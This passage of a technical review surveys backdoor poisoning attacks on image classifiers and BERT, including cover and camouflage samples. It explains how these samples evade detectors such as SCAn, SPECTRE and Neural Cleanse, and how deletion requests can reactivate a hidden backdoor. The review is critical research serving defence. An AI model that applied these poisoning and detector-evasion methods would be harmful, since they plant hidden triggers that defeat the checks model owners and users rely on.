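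Peng and colleagues instead compare smoothed and ordinary attacks that alter the same total number of pictures, including those that keep their labels. They also suggest that covers could mislead a person inspecting the data, because many triggered pictures would not have the target label. But covers also put more triggered pictures in front of that person, and Peng and colleagues report no test with human inspectors.

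### Other datasets and networks

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on GTSRB and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs with much larger pictures than CIFAR-10. The comparison with plain blending is the most informative, because both attacks use the same trigger image:

| Dataset and attack | Attack success | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
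|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, plain blending | 86.4% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 82.2% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagenette, plain blending | 93.1% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imagenette, Adaptive-Blend | 60.8% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last four columns give the share of payload samples each detector removed. On GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend evaded SCAn and SPECTRE, but so did plain blending, so this is not evidence that covers helped. SPECTRE detected only BadNet among the six attacks tested on that dataset. The GTSRB evidence for Adaptive-Blend comes from the two older detectors, especially Activation Clustering, whose removal rate fell from 84.8% to 0%.

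The pattern is reversed on Imagenette, where Activation Clustering and SCAn missed plain blending as well as Adaptive-Blend, while SPECTRE found all of the plain-blending poison and none of Adaptive-Blend's. Adaptive-Blend also lost much more attack success there, 32 points compared with 4 on GTSRB. These comparisons reflect its weaker training trigger as well as its covers, and neither dataset has an ablation that separates the two.

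Adaptive-Patch did worse on traffic signs, with a success rate of 63.1%, even though Qi and colleagues had increased the payload samples from 0.3% of the data to 0.5%. They attribute the low rate to the larger number of classes. Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the payload samples, but also a quarter of the clean data. Qi and colleagues give no success rate after retraining here, but they had used twice as many covers as payload samples. If Spectral Signatures removed covers at the same rate as clean pictures, the covers would have outnumbered the surviving payload samples by roughly six to one, and the backdoor would probably have been weak.

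They also trained VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE removed no payload samples from either attack on either network. Spectral Signatures removed about 3% on MobileNet-V2, but on VGG-16 it removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's. Attack success stayed between 72% and 97%, except for Adaptive-Patch on VGG-16, where it was 63.6%.

These tests include no ordinary attacks, so we can't tell whether the detectors would have found plain blending on these networks. The GTSRB results show why that comparison matters. On MobileNet-V2, SCAn hadn't finished after two hours with 1,280-dimensional representations, so Qi and colleagues reduced them to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis. As with the two-dimensional plots of TaCT, this could have discarded the direction that separated the two groups.

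Other groups' results vary a lot, even on one dataset. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), Adaptive-Blend succeeded 90.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, slightly more than Qi and colleagues measured without covers. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* reported 83.0%. Success rates differ between setups by more than the 12.5 points that covers took off in the original experiment, so the effect of covers can only be measured by comparing attacks within one setup.

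*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) compares Adaptive-Blend with plain blending in three sets of runs on ResNet-18. Without a defence, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 64.5% to 69.2% of the time, while plain blending succeeded 77.9% to 83.9% of the time. The gap of 13 to 16 points is close to Qi and colleagues' figure.

The results against detectors agree less well. SCAn again failed to stop Adaptive-Blend, but Spectral Signatures cut the attack's success rate to between 4.8% and 7.3%, and Activation Clustering to between 10.2% and 23.5%, compared with 62.0% and 76.0% in Qi and colleagues' main experiment. More payload samples or a different network could explain the difference, but in either case covers don't reliably defeat even the older detectors.

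### Defences that don't look for separate groups

Qi and colleagues also tried five defences that don't rely on latent separability. Three of them try to remove the backdoor from a trained network, and the table gives the attack success rate that remained:

| Defence | Plain blending | Adaptive-Blend | BadNet | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 78.1% | 77.5% | 88.9% | 99.5% |
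| Neural Cleanse | 87.5% | 72.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 4.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 19.5% |

Neural Cleanse almost eliminated Adaptive-Patch, and accuracy on clean pictures remained at 89.2%. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers that work on every class, and Adaptive-Patch uses such a trigger. The covers train the network to resist one faint patch, but two opaque patches still work, as the attack requires.

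TaCT has the opposite weakness. Neural Cleanse missed it, but SCAn and SPECTRE found its payload samples on CIFAR-10. A defender with both the training data and the trained network could use both kinds of detector, and at least one kind would have caught each of these two attacks on that dataset.

Neural Cleanse did little against the blending attacks, with or without covers. A blended trigger spans the whole picture, so Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small pattern, is likely to miss it. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, failed against all four attacks, so its results aren't evidence about covers either.

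STRIP gave mixed results when Qi and colleagues used it to clean the training set. It removed 17.3% of plain blending's payload samples and 0.7% of Adaptive-Blend's, while discarding about 10% of the clean pictures. Random removal at that rate would have caught about 10% of the payload samples, so the network's predictions on Adaptive-Blend's payload samples must have looked less suspicious than its predictions on clean pictures. Among the patch attacks, STRIP removed 100% of BadNet's payload samples and 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's, though the two attacks use different patches.

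Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the 1% of training pictures with the lowest loss, on the theory that a network learns a backdoor unusually fast. In the adaptive attacks, none of the pictures it set aside were payload samples. That fits the idea that covers make the backdoor harder to learn, but the method barely worked on the ordinary attacks either. For BadNet, only 4.2% of the pictures it set aside were payload samples, about 21 out of 500.

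Neural Attention Distillation was the only one of the five defences to reduce all four attacks substantially. It first trains a copy of the network further on a small set of clean pictures, then uses that copy as a teacher for the original. It doesn't need to estimate the trigger or find the poisoned pictures, so covers can't defeat it by making either task harder. The adaptive attacks kept more of their success than the ordinary ones, and Adaptive-Patch's 19.5% success rate is just below the 20% at which Qi and colleagues count an attack as having survived. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from about 92% to about 81%.

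## Unequal triggers for payload and cover samples, 2022 to 2023

The adaptive attacks are meant to work on every class except the target, so they are no use to an attacker who wants only one class misclassified. TaCT was designed for that attacker, but Wang and colleagues found that in attacks of its kind, the settings that keep false triggering low also reduce attack success. They presented an alternative, CASSOCK, at the security conference AsiaCCS in 2023. Yansong Gao, the lead author of STRIP, co-authored the paper.

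According to CASSOCK, the problem with earlier source-restricted attacks is that they put the same patch on payload and cover samples, so the network has to learn opposite responses to one pattern. CASSOCK has three versions, which vary the patch's transparency, its content, or both between the two kinds of sample.

### Faint on the payload samples, opaque on the covers

In the transparency version, payload samples carry a see-through patch and covers carry the same patch at full opacity. The attacker uses the opaque patch at test time. Wang and colleagues expect the model to become sensitive to even a faint trigger on source-class pictures, so an opaque one should have a strong effect. They also expect the model to learn to resist the opaque trigger on pictures of other classes.

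The margin example from the discussion of TaCT shows part of the reason. Clean pictures had a margin of $-4$, and the trigger added $g$ to every picture and a further $s$ to pictures from the source class. Suppose these effects are proportional to the opacity $a$ of the patch:

$$m(T(x)) = m(x) + a\,\bigl(g + s\cdot[\,y\in S\,]\bigr).$$

If payload samples have $a = 0.5$, the network can fit them only if $g+s > 8$, while the opaque covers require $g < 4$. An opaque patch on a stop sign then gives a margin above $+4$. With opaque payload samples, fitting requires only $g+s > 4$, so the margin might be barely above zero. The extra margin helps on new pictures, where the trigger may work less well than in training.

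Qi and colleagues weaken the trigger on both payload samples and covers. In the example, half-strength covers only require $g < 8$, so an opaque patch could give a yield sign a margin of almost $+4$. This suits their attack because they want the trigger to work on all classes. In a source-restricted attack, the same result would be false triggering, so the covers need the full-strength patch.

Faint training triggers predate both attacks. Qi and colleagues trace them to a 2017 paper by Chen et al. (not the Chen of Activation Clustering), which used them to hide the poisoning from people inspecting the data. CASSOCK loses some of that concealment because its cover samples show the patch clearly, though with correct labels.

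The example doesn't explain why false triggering should fall, because an ordinary source-restricted attack with opaque patches has the same covers and therefore the same limit of $g < 4$. False triggering may fall because the network learns to separate the patches by opacity. In CASSOCK's training set, every faint patch comes with the target label and every opaque patch with a true label. A network that relied on opacity would ignore opaque patches on yield signs, but it would also ignore them on stop signs, and the attack would fail.

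The choice of test patches therefore matters. Wang and colleagues' introduction specifies opaque patches on source-class pictures, but their evaluation section mentions only 2,000 poisoned samples and 2,000 cover samples. This could mean that the test pictures had the same opacities as the training pictures. If so, a network could score well on both rates by responding to opacity alone. Testing every class at both opacities would rule this out.

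### Results with one source class

The baseline in Wang and colleagues' experiments puts the same patch, a small square in the bottom right corner, on payload samples and covers. Each attack had one source class and one target class and altered 5% of the samples. The results are averages over six runs with different, randomly chosen classes. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the false trigger rate:

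| Dataset | Baseline | Transparency | Target-class features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% / 5.6% | 99.1% / 0.7% | 96.4% / 3.8% | 97.3% / 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% / 13.7% | 95.3% / 1.5% | 93.5% / 2.7% | 96.3% / 1.7% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% / 15.1% | 95.9% / 2.3% | 94.6% / 3.5% | 96.2% / 1.9% |

The transparency version improved both attack success and false triggering on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it cut false triggering by almost nine-tenths and raised attack success by 2.4 percentage points. Based on the margin example, most of the gain would be expected in attack success, although the baseline's success was already above 92% and couldn't rise much. Clean accuracy was at most 1.3 points below that of an unpoisoned network.

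It isn't clear how many pictures the 5% represents. The algorithm takes one percentage of the source class for payload samples and another of the non-source classes for covers. On CIFAR-10, 5% of each gives 250 payload samples and 2,000 covers, a cover ratio of 8. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues write that they use equal numbers of payload samples and covers, a ratio of 1. The percentages can't refer to the whole training set, because a later experiment uses up to 60% payload samples. That would be 30,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and each class has only 5,000.

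They also tried the transparency idea on CIFAR-10 with three less conspicuous triggers: a reflection, a slight warping, and a patch hidden in pictures that look like the target class. Attack success was between 90.8% and 94.7%, and false triggering was between 2.9% and 5.6%. They report no equal-trigger baselines for these three, so we can't tell how much the unequal strengths contributed.

### Face recognition

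False triggering is a practical problem in face recognition if the trigger is something people wear. Wang and colleagues used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger and the LFW dataset, which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They retrained the last four layers of a pretrained face recognition network on the poisoned data. The source class was one man, George Robertson, and the attack was meant to make the network identify him as Colin Powell when he wears the sunglasses.

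The baseline succeeded 48.7% of the time and the transparency version 86.1%, with false triggering at 0% for both attacks. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, because neither attack can raise its success rate by allowing false triggering. Clean accuracy was 93.7% for the baseline and 93.8% for the transparency version, compared with 94.4% without poison. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task's complexity makes it hard for the baseline model to learn opposite effects from the same glasses.

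But the result comes from one pair of people and possibly very little data. People in LFW have 2.3 photographs each on average. George Robertson may well have more, but 5% of his would still be only a few, and Wang and colleagues don't give the number.

In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later ran a CASSOCK attack on photographs of 83 celebrities and measured 100% attack success. Two of them had worked on CASSOCK, so the result isn't fully independent. They report attack success and clean accuracy but not the false trigger rate, so we don't know whether the backdoor stayed confined to its source class.

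### More payload samples, more covers

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportions on CIFAR-10. Raising the payload samples from 10% to 60%, with covers kept at 10%, increased both attack success and false triggering for the baseline and for every version of CASSOCK. Both rates fell when they instead kept the payload samples at 10% and raised the covers from 10% to 60%. In their published curves, the CASSOCK attacks had higher attack success and less false triggering than the baseline.

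Changing the proportions alone therefore improves one rate at the expense of the other. Adding covers to the baseline reduces leakage but also lowers attack success, whereas unequal triggers improved both rates at the same proportions.

Covers did not reduce TaCT's attack success, but Tang and colleagues' sweep stopped at a cover ratio of 0.5. Wang and colleagues' sweep starts at a ratio of 8 if the percentages refer to the source and non-source classes, or at 1 if it begins with equal numbers of cover and payload samples. Covers could well have almost no effect on attack success up to some ratio and reduce it considerably beyond that. The top of Wang and colleagues' sweep isn't a realistic poisoning attack. If the percentages refer to classes, 60% covers means 24,000 images, and with the payload samples the attacker would have altered 49% of the training set.

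Clean accuracy rose slightly as covers were added. Wang and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, since correctly labelled pictures with a patch give the network more variation to learn from.

Adding source classes raised both rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network then learns a more general trigger. This fits the leakage experiments without covers, where taking payload samples from more classes also made the trigger spread. Putting several source-restricted backdoors into one network, each with its own trigger, made every attack worse, with lower attack success and clean accuracy and more false triggering.

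When Wang and colleagues replaced their eight-layer network with the larger ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, attack success rose slightly and false triggering fell. If the larger network had simply memorised the covers, false triggering on new pictures should not have fallen. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Further training on clean data weakened all the attacks. After 100 passes over a set of clean images, with only the last four layers being updated, the baseline's attack success rate had dropped to about 61%, while the CASSOCK attacks retained more of their success.

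### A trigger made from target-class features

The second version of CASSOCK makes its trigger from pieces of the target class, because many detectors rely on a trigger looking unlike anything in the normal data. Wang and colleagues take ten clean pictures that a network confidently assigns to the target class. They find the small regions that preserve this prediction when noise replaces everything else, and use those regions as the trigger. If the target class is "horse", payload samples and covers both contain bits of horse.

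This makes the training task harder, because a payload sample now has features of both the source class and the target class. Wang and colleagues therefore change the loss function to

$$L_c = L_p + \gamma\cdot \mathrm{SIM},$$

where $L_p$ is the usual sum of errors over clean, payload and cover samples, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the extra term. They describe SIM as a contrastive term, which should make samples with the same label more alike and samples with different labels less alike. As printed, though, its formula only adds up the ordinary classification errors on clean source-class pictures, clean target-class pictures and payload samples, so it gives these groups more weight. Without it, the attack had lower clean accuracy, lower attack success and more false triggering on all three datasets.

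They tested all the attacks against three defences. In the table, each cell gives the result on CIFAR-10 and then on GTSRB:

| Defence | Baseline | Transparency | Target-class features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn, datasets detected | 64% / 61% | 35% / 31% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Neural Cleanse on every pair of classes, networks detected | 41% / 46% | 22% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Februus, triggered pictures repaired | 61% / 57% | 27% / 25% | 11% / 13% | 6% / 4% |

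Februus cuts out the region that most influenced a prediction and fills the gap with generated content. The Neural Cleanse row gives results for the search over all pairs, which Tang and colleagues had dismissed as too slow. Wang and colleagues ran it on 100 networks per attack, so it is feasible with 43 classes, but it detected fewer than half of the networks with the baseline backdoor.

The transparency version roughly halved SCAn's detection rate, though not necessarily because of the covers. SCAn looks for two groups in the target class, which contains the payload samples but no covers, and fainter patches probably make payload samples look more like clean ones. Qi and colleagues found that a weaker training trigger also lowered SPECTRE's elimination rate, even without covers. Wang and colleagues didn't include an attack with equally faint patches on payload samples and covers, which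 would show what the contrast in opacity adds.

SCAn's rates of 0% to 3% do not show that someone who only poisons data can evade it. Both versions with a target-class trigger use the altered loss, so the attacker has to control training. Yet Wang and colleagues describe SCAn as a defence for victims who collect public data and train the network themselves, and note that the attacker can't then tamper with the model. The transparency version avoids this problem because it uses the ordinary loss.

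### Why the baselines differ

The size of CASSOCK's improvement depends on the baseline. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues' baseline had a false trigger rate of 15.1%, whereas Tang and colleagues measured 4.7% for TaCT with their largest set of covers and 12.1% with their smallest. Wang and colleagues' baseline also had lower attack success than TaCT with the most covers (93.4% against 98.0%), so it was worse on both measures rather than trading one for the other.

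| | TaCT on GTSRB | CASSOCK's baseline on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Payload samples | 2% of the training set, about 800 | 5%, or about 46 if taken from an average source class |
| Covers | about 40 to 400 | about 1,870, or about 46 if equal in number to the payload samples |
| Network | 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers | ResNet20 |
| Picture size | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 |
| Classes | one source class | average of six random choices |

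The number of covers could explain the extra leakage only if Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of cover and payload samples. That would mean about 46 covers across 41 non-source classes, or roughly one per class, which is close to the smallest set in the TaCT sweep, where leakage was 12.1%. If they used about 1,870 covers, false triggering should have been lower than TaCT's, judging by their own sweep. The network, the trigger or the choice of classes would then have to explain the difference. For example, a few source classes that closely resemble other signs could considerably raise an average over six runs.

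Differences in how the rate is defined don't explain the gap either. Wang and colleagues count only triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class. Tang and colleagues' column may also include other mistakes, in which case TaCT's actual false trigger rate was below 4.7% and the gap is even larger.

CASSOCK's advantage on GTSRB looks much smaller when compared with TaCT using the most covers. CASSOCK's transparency version had a false trigger rate of 2.3%, about half of TaCT's, but its attack success was 95.9%, about two percentage points lower. The setups differ too much to rank the two attacks. Running TaCT with Tang and colleagues' proportions on Wang and colleagues' network would better show how much the unequal triggers add.

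On CIFAR-10, the baseline's 13.7% is close to the 12.4% and 19.7% that Gao and colleagues measured for two non-source classes in their STRIP test, though they used seven source classes instead of one.

Leakage can be much worse on other kinds of data. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tests source-restricted attacks on spiking neural networks, which process information as brief pulses, using a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera. With three source classes, attack success ranged from 79.0% to 83.7% and the false trigger rate from 26.8% to 41.3%, depending on the trigger. The networks also misclassified about a third of clean pictures. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 4% of clean pictures would be assigned to the target class, so the trigger must account for most of the leakage.

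## Correctly labelled triggered samples used for other ends, 2020 to 2026

TaCT's cover samples teach a network which classes the trigger should work on. Correctly labelled samples can also teach it what counts as the trigger. The attacker adds pictures with a wrong or incomplete version of the trigger and keeps their correct labels, so that only the right version activates the backdoor. These pictures aren't strictly cover samples, because they don't carry the working trigger, but they limit the backdoor in much the same way.

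Attackers can also use correctly labelled triggered pictures to suppress a backdoor temporarily. With enough of them in the training set, the trigger hardly works until the victim deletes them.

### A separate trigger for every picture

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave every picture its own trigger. A second network, the generator, takes a picture and produces a pattern that should work only on that picture. In the post-it example, each stop sign would have its own post-it design, and a stop sign with another sign's post-it would still be classified as a stop sign.

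The attacker trains the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the picture it was made for. In training, 10% of pictures carry their own trigger and the target label, and another 10% carry a trigger made for a different picture and keep their correct label.

Training without the mismatched samples left clean accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10 unchanged, but accuracy on pictures with another picture's trigger was only about 10%. With ten equal classes, a network that put every picture in the target class would score 10%, so any trigger apparently worked on almost any picture. Neural Cleanse easily detected this version, with an anomaly index of 9.43 against a threshold of 2. It missed the version trained with mismatched samples, as expected when no single pattern works on all pictures.

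A few mismatched samples produced most of the effect. In Nguyen and Tran's experiments, a 2.5% share of mismatched samples raised accuracy on mismatched triggers by about 70 percentage points, to 80%. Increasing the share to 50% raised accuracy only to 93%. TaCT's false triggering also levelled off as covers increased.

The attack also needs a training term that pushes the generator to make different patterns for different pictures. Without it, the generator produced one pattern for every picture, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 10% even on clean pictures. Nguyen and Tran blame the contradiction of giving the same trigger different labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues' random labels create the same contradiction and barely affected clean accuracy. But their triggered pictures made up less than 1% of the training set, compared with 20% in this attack,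 and they had no generator learning alongside the classifier.

### The right distortion and the wrong ones

The trigger in Nguyen and Tran's *WaNet* (2021) is a fixed, slight warp of the whole image. During training, 10% of images get this warp and the target label. Another 20% get a randomly altered version of the warp and keep their true labels.

Again, leaving out the random warps made little difference to clean accuracy or attack success, but Neural Cleanse then detected the backdoor. For the target class "airplane", it recovered a pattern of a few scattered points, whereas a clean network needed a large, airplane-like shape. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the network had learned small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Random warps presumably leave similar traces, so giving them correct labels makes the traces a poor predictor of the target class.

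The results for both attacks, with the near-miss samples included in training, were:

| Attack and dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with the wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |
| WaNet, MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
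| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| WaNet, CelebA (faces) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The last column includes all misclassifications, not only those into the target class. On CIFAR-10, random warps lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points for WaNet, so they can rarely have activated the backdoor. Mismatched triggers lowered it by 6.5 points for the input-aware attack, either because they still activated the backdoor on some pictures or because the patterns made small pictures harder to recognise.

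The WaNet ablation measured detection but not accuracy on random warps, so it doesn't show how often a wrong warp would have activated the backdoor without the extra samples. Nguyen and Tran also compared 5,000 clean samples with 1,172 payload samples along the single direction that Spectral Signatures uses, and found that the two groups overlapped completely. They didn't repeat this comparison on a network trained without the random warps, so it doesn't show that the warps hid the payload samples. The groups could also still differ in other directions, as TaCT's did.

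### Parts of a trigger sentence

In text, a trigger can be a whole sentence, such as "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, used this sentence to backdoor the language model BERT on IMDB film reviews. The full sentence triggered the backdoor 96.0% of the time, but its first eight words alone did so 94.4% of the time. Ordinary reviewers might well write those words, and their misclassified reviews could expose the backdoor.

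Yang and colleagues therefore chose three words from the sentence and trained the model to respond only when all three appear. They inserted each pair of these words into 10% of the texts from every class, without changing the labels. They made the payload samples, which contain all three words, from 10% of the texts outside the target class. With two classes of equal size, this gives six partial-trigger samples for every payload sample.

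Some of the partial-trigger samples belong to the target class, unlike TaCT's covers. Yang and colleagues warn that the word pairs would otherwise become triggers for a new backdoor. For example, if the target is "negative" and the attacker inserts pairs only into positive reviews, the model could learn that a pair means "positive". Image attacks with covers from many classes avoid this problem because the covers don't all have the same label.

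They compared the attack with an ordinary one that uses the whole sentence. In the table, "partial triggering" is the share of texts outside the target class that the model assigns to the target when they contain only part of the trigger:

| Dataset | Attack success, whole sentence | Attack success, three words | Partial triggering, whole sentence | Partial triggering, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
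| IMDB | 95.97% | 95.66% | 63.85% | 8.35% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.50% | 99.98% | 55.23% | 4.11% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.54% | 97.18% | 72.02% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.00% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.49% | 98.50% | 99.23% | 10.27% |

Much of the remaining 8.35% on IMDB is probably ordinary error, because a clean BERT model also assigned 5.8% to 6.9% of reviews containing parts of the sentence to the target class. The partial-trigger samples may not account for the whole improvement, because the two attacks also train different parts of the model. The ordinary attack retrains the whole model, while the three-word attack changes only the embeddings of the trigger words, the lists of numbers that represent those words in the model.

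The more precise trigger was also less durable in one test. After models backdoored with Yelp data were trained further on clean IMDB reviews, the three-word trigger worked only 40.2% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the whole sentence. In two other tests of this kind, the three-word trigger still worked at least 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model retains a fixed sentence more easily than a combination of separate words.

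All three papers assume that the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. The input-aware attack needs this control because the generator and the classifier learn together, and the text attack needs it because the attacker chooses which parts of the model to change. WaNet changes only the images and labels, so an attacker who controls only the data could in principle use it, but they would have to alter 30% of the training set.

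### Poison that waits for a deletion request

Covers weaken a backdoor meant to work on every class, and enough of them might make its trigger rarely work. Such a backdoor would be useless to the attacker unless the covers were removed after the victim tested the model.

Data-deletion rights could make that possible. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to delete a person's data on request, and regulators' guidance suggests this may extend to models trained on the data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the deleted data. Retraining from scratch without that data is the ideal method, but it can be slow, so researchers have developed faster approximations. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes unlearning as a way to clean up a model after a poisoning or backdoor attack.

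Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, showed that unlearning can also set off an attack. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test picture. This isn't a backdoor attack, because the attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to that picture or alter it in any other way. The attacker adds two sets of pictures to the training data: a poison set, which would cause the mistake, and a camouflage set, which cancels the poison set's effect. In both sets the labels look correct and the changes to the pictures are barely visible. The model classifies the chosen picture correctly until the attacker asks the victim to delete the camouflage set and the victim retrains.

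This lets the attacker choose when the attack begins. Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform whose classifier blocks inappropriate images. Shortly before an election, an attacker could use a deletion request to make the classifier label a damaging image of a politician as safe.

They use a simple case to show how added data can cancel poison. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and the loss is $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score. For every poison sample $(x, y)$, the attacker adds the same picture with the opposite label. The two losses add up to

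$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0,$$

so the pair has no effect on training, whatever the model's parameters are. With the usual loss for classifiers, a payload sample and a matching cover don't cancel like this. As with Qi and colleagues' random labels, equal numbers only pull triggered pictures towards a tie, so an attacker who wants to suppress the trigger needs more covers than payload samples.

For neural networks, Di and colleagues instead adjusted the camouflage pictures so that training on them pushes the chosen picture back towards its correct class. This requires knowing the victim's architecture and how a trained model's loss responds to small changes in its parameters. They tested the method mainly with retraining from scratch, and it also worked with one approximate unlearning method.

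### Suppressing a backdoor and restoring it

Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, applied the idea to backdoors with triggers and needed no access to the model. Their camouflage samples are triggered pictures with correct labels and a little random noise, five for every payload sample. They tested four triggers on each of four datasets, and the average attack success rates were:

| Dataset | No camouflage | With camouflage | After deleting the camouflage |
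|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

Clean accuracy was on average about 1.3 percentage points lower with camouflage and 1.4 points lower after its deletion.

The high success rates after deletion aren't surprising. Alam and colleagues used exact unlearning, which should give the same kind of model as retraining without the deleted samples. The remaining clean data and payload samples make up an ordinary poisoned training set. The more informative result is how far the camouflage suppressed the trigger.

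The noise seems to matter little. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success was between 17.7% and 18.2% at three noise levels that span a factor of 100. It was 20.6% at the lowest level tested, which was ten times weaker than the weakest of those three. Only the strongest noise made the camouflage much less effective, raising attack success to 33.6%. So the suppression comes mostly from the correct labels, and the camouflage samples act much like the covers in Qi and colleagues' attacks.

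The CIFAR-10 results are another test of the estimate that attack success falls to about $1-\eta$. With one camouflage sample per payload sample, the estimate is 50%, and the four triggers succeeded 51.8% to 63.4% of the time. With five, the estimate is 16.7%, and the measured rates were 17.3% to 18.7%.

That close match may be partly coincidental, because the averages on the other three datasets are well below 16.7%. If Alam and colleagues counted triggered pictures whose true class is the target class, those pictures would make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test but a much smaller share of the others. The CIFAR-10 rate for the remaining classes would then be roughly 10%, similar to the rates on the other datasets.

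The sweep also suggests that the attacker can regain a partly working backdoor without having every camouflage sample deleted. If the attacker starts with five camouflage samples per payload sample and the provider deletes four-fifths of the camouflage samples, equal numbers of each remain. Exact unlearning should then bring attack success on CIFAR-10 back to between 52% and 63%.

The attack can require a lot of data. With the patch trigger, the payload samples equalled 1% of the clean dataset, which on CIFAR-10 is 500 samples, and there were another 2,500 camouflage samples. With the WaNet trigger, the payload share was 10%, or 5,000 samples, with 25,000 camouflage samples. A provider would probably notice one user asking to delete 25,000 camouflage samples, though an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

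### What the detectors tested before deletion

Alam and colleagues tested STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between features inside the network. With the patch trigger and equal numbers of camouflage and payload samples, all three detected the backdoor on all four datasets. With four camouflage samples per payload sample, all three missed it. Some of these results were close to the detection threshold. For example, Beatrix's score on CIFAR-10 was 7.01, against a threshold of 7.39.

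STRIP and Neural Cleanse depend on the trigger working reliably, and it mostly doesn't before the cover samples are deleted. Their failure at that point is therefore weak evidence of whether they could detect the restored backdoor. After deletion, the network should behave like one with an ordinary backdoor, which both methods can often detect. The payload samples are in the training set throughout, but the experiments didn't include filters such as SCAn or SPECTRE that search for them there.

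### Handling deletion requests

A provider that tests a model only before release could therefore miss this attack. It would need to repeat the tests after each substantial deletion, even when the deleted data looked harmless.

The request also gives the provider evidence, because it identifies the camouflage samples. Alam and colleagues suggest examining these samples and the model's outputs on them, but they don't test this defence. For example, the provider could delay erasing the pictures until it had run them through the updated model. If the trigger works again, the model should assign most of them to a single wrong class. After an ordinary request, it should still classify most of the pictures correctly. The provider would also have to combine requests from different accounts, in case the attacker had split the pictures among them.

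Running an existing poison detector on data submitted for unlearning may not be enough. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) studied attacks that use benign data against unlearning systems, and none of the poisoned-sample detectors it tested on CIFAR-10 found that data. Camouflage samples could be easier to find because they carry a trigger, which the benign data did not.

The provider's own clean-up could also strengthen the backdoor, just as the attacker's request would, if it removed the camouflage samples but missed the payload samples. Incomplete removal is already a problem with ordinary poison. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) studied cases where the defender has found only some of the poisoned samples. Retraining without the samples it had found removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the undiscovered samples put the trigger back into the new model. A method that changes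 the trained model to neutralise the trigger removed 93.72%.

An attacker might also use unlearning to erase a backdoor after exploiting it. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) optimised a trigger so that the backdoor works well at first but is easy to unlearn. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its success rate was comparable to that of leading attacks, and unlearning effectively removed it. A provider investigating an incident would also need a copy of the model from before the unlearning, because checking only the updated model would miss this attack.

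## Detectors tested against cover-based attacks, 2023 to 2026

SCAn, SPECTRE and their predecessors train a network on the suspect data in the usual way and then look for traces of poison in its representations. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue that this gives the attacker too much influence, because an attacker can choose poison that leaves few traces. Since the defender controls the training, they can instead train a network solely to expose the poison. Qi and Xie also led the work on Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, attacks they were trying to detect with this approach.

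### Confusion training

Confusion training trains a network to misclassify clean pictures while still letting it learn the trigger. It needs a small set of clean pictures, 2,000 by default on CIFAR-10. The pictures don't need to come with labels, because a normally trained network can supply them.

At each step the defender takes one batch from the suspect training set, with its labels unchanged, and one batch of clean pictures with random wrong labels. The loss is

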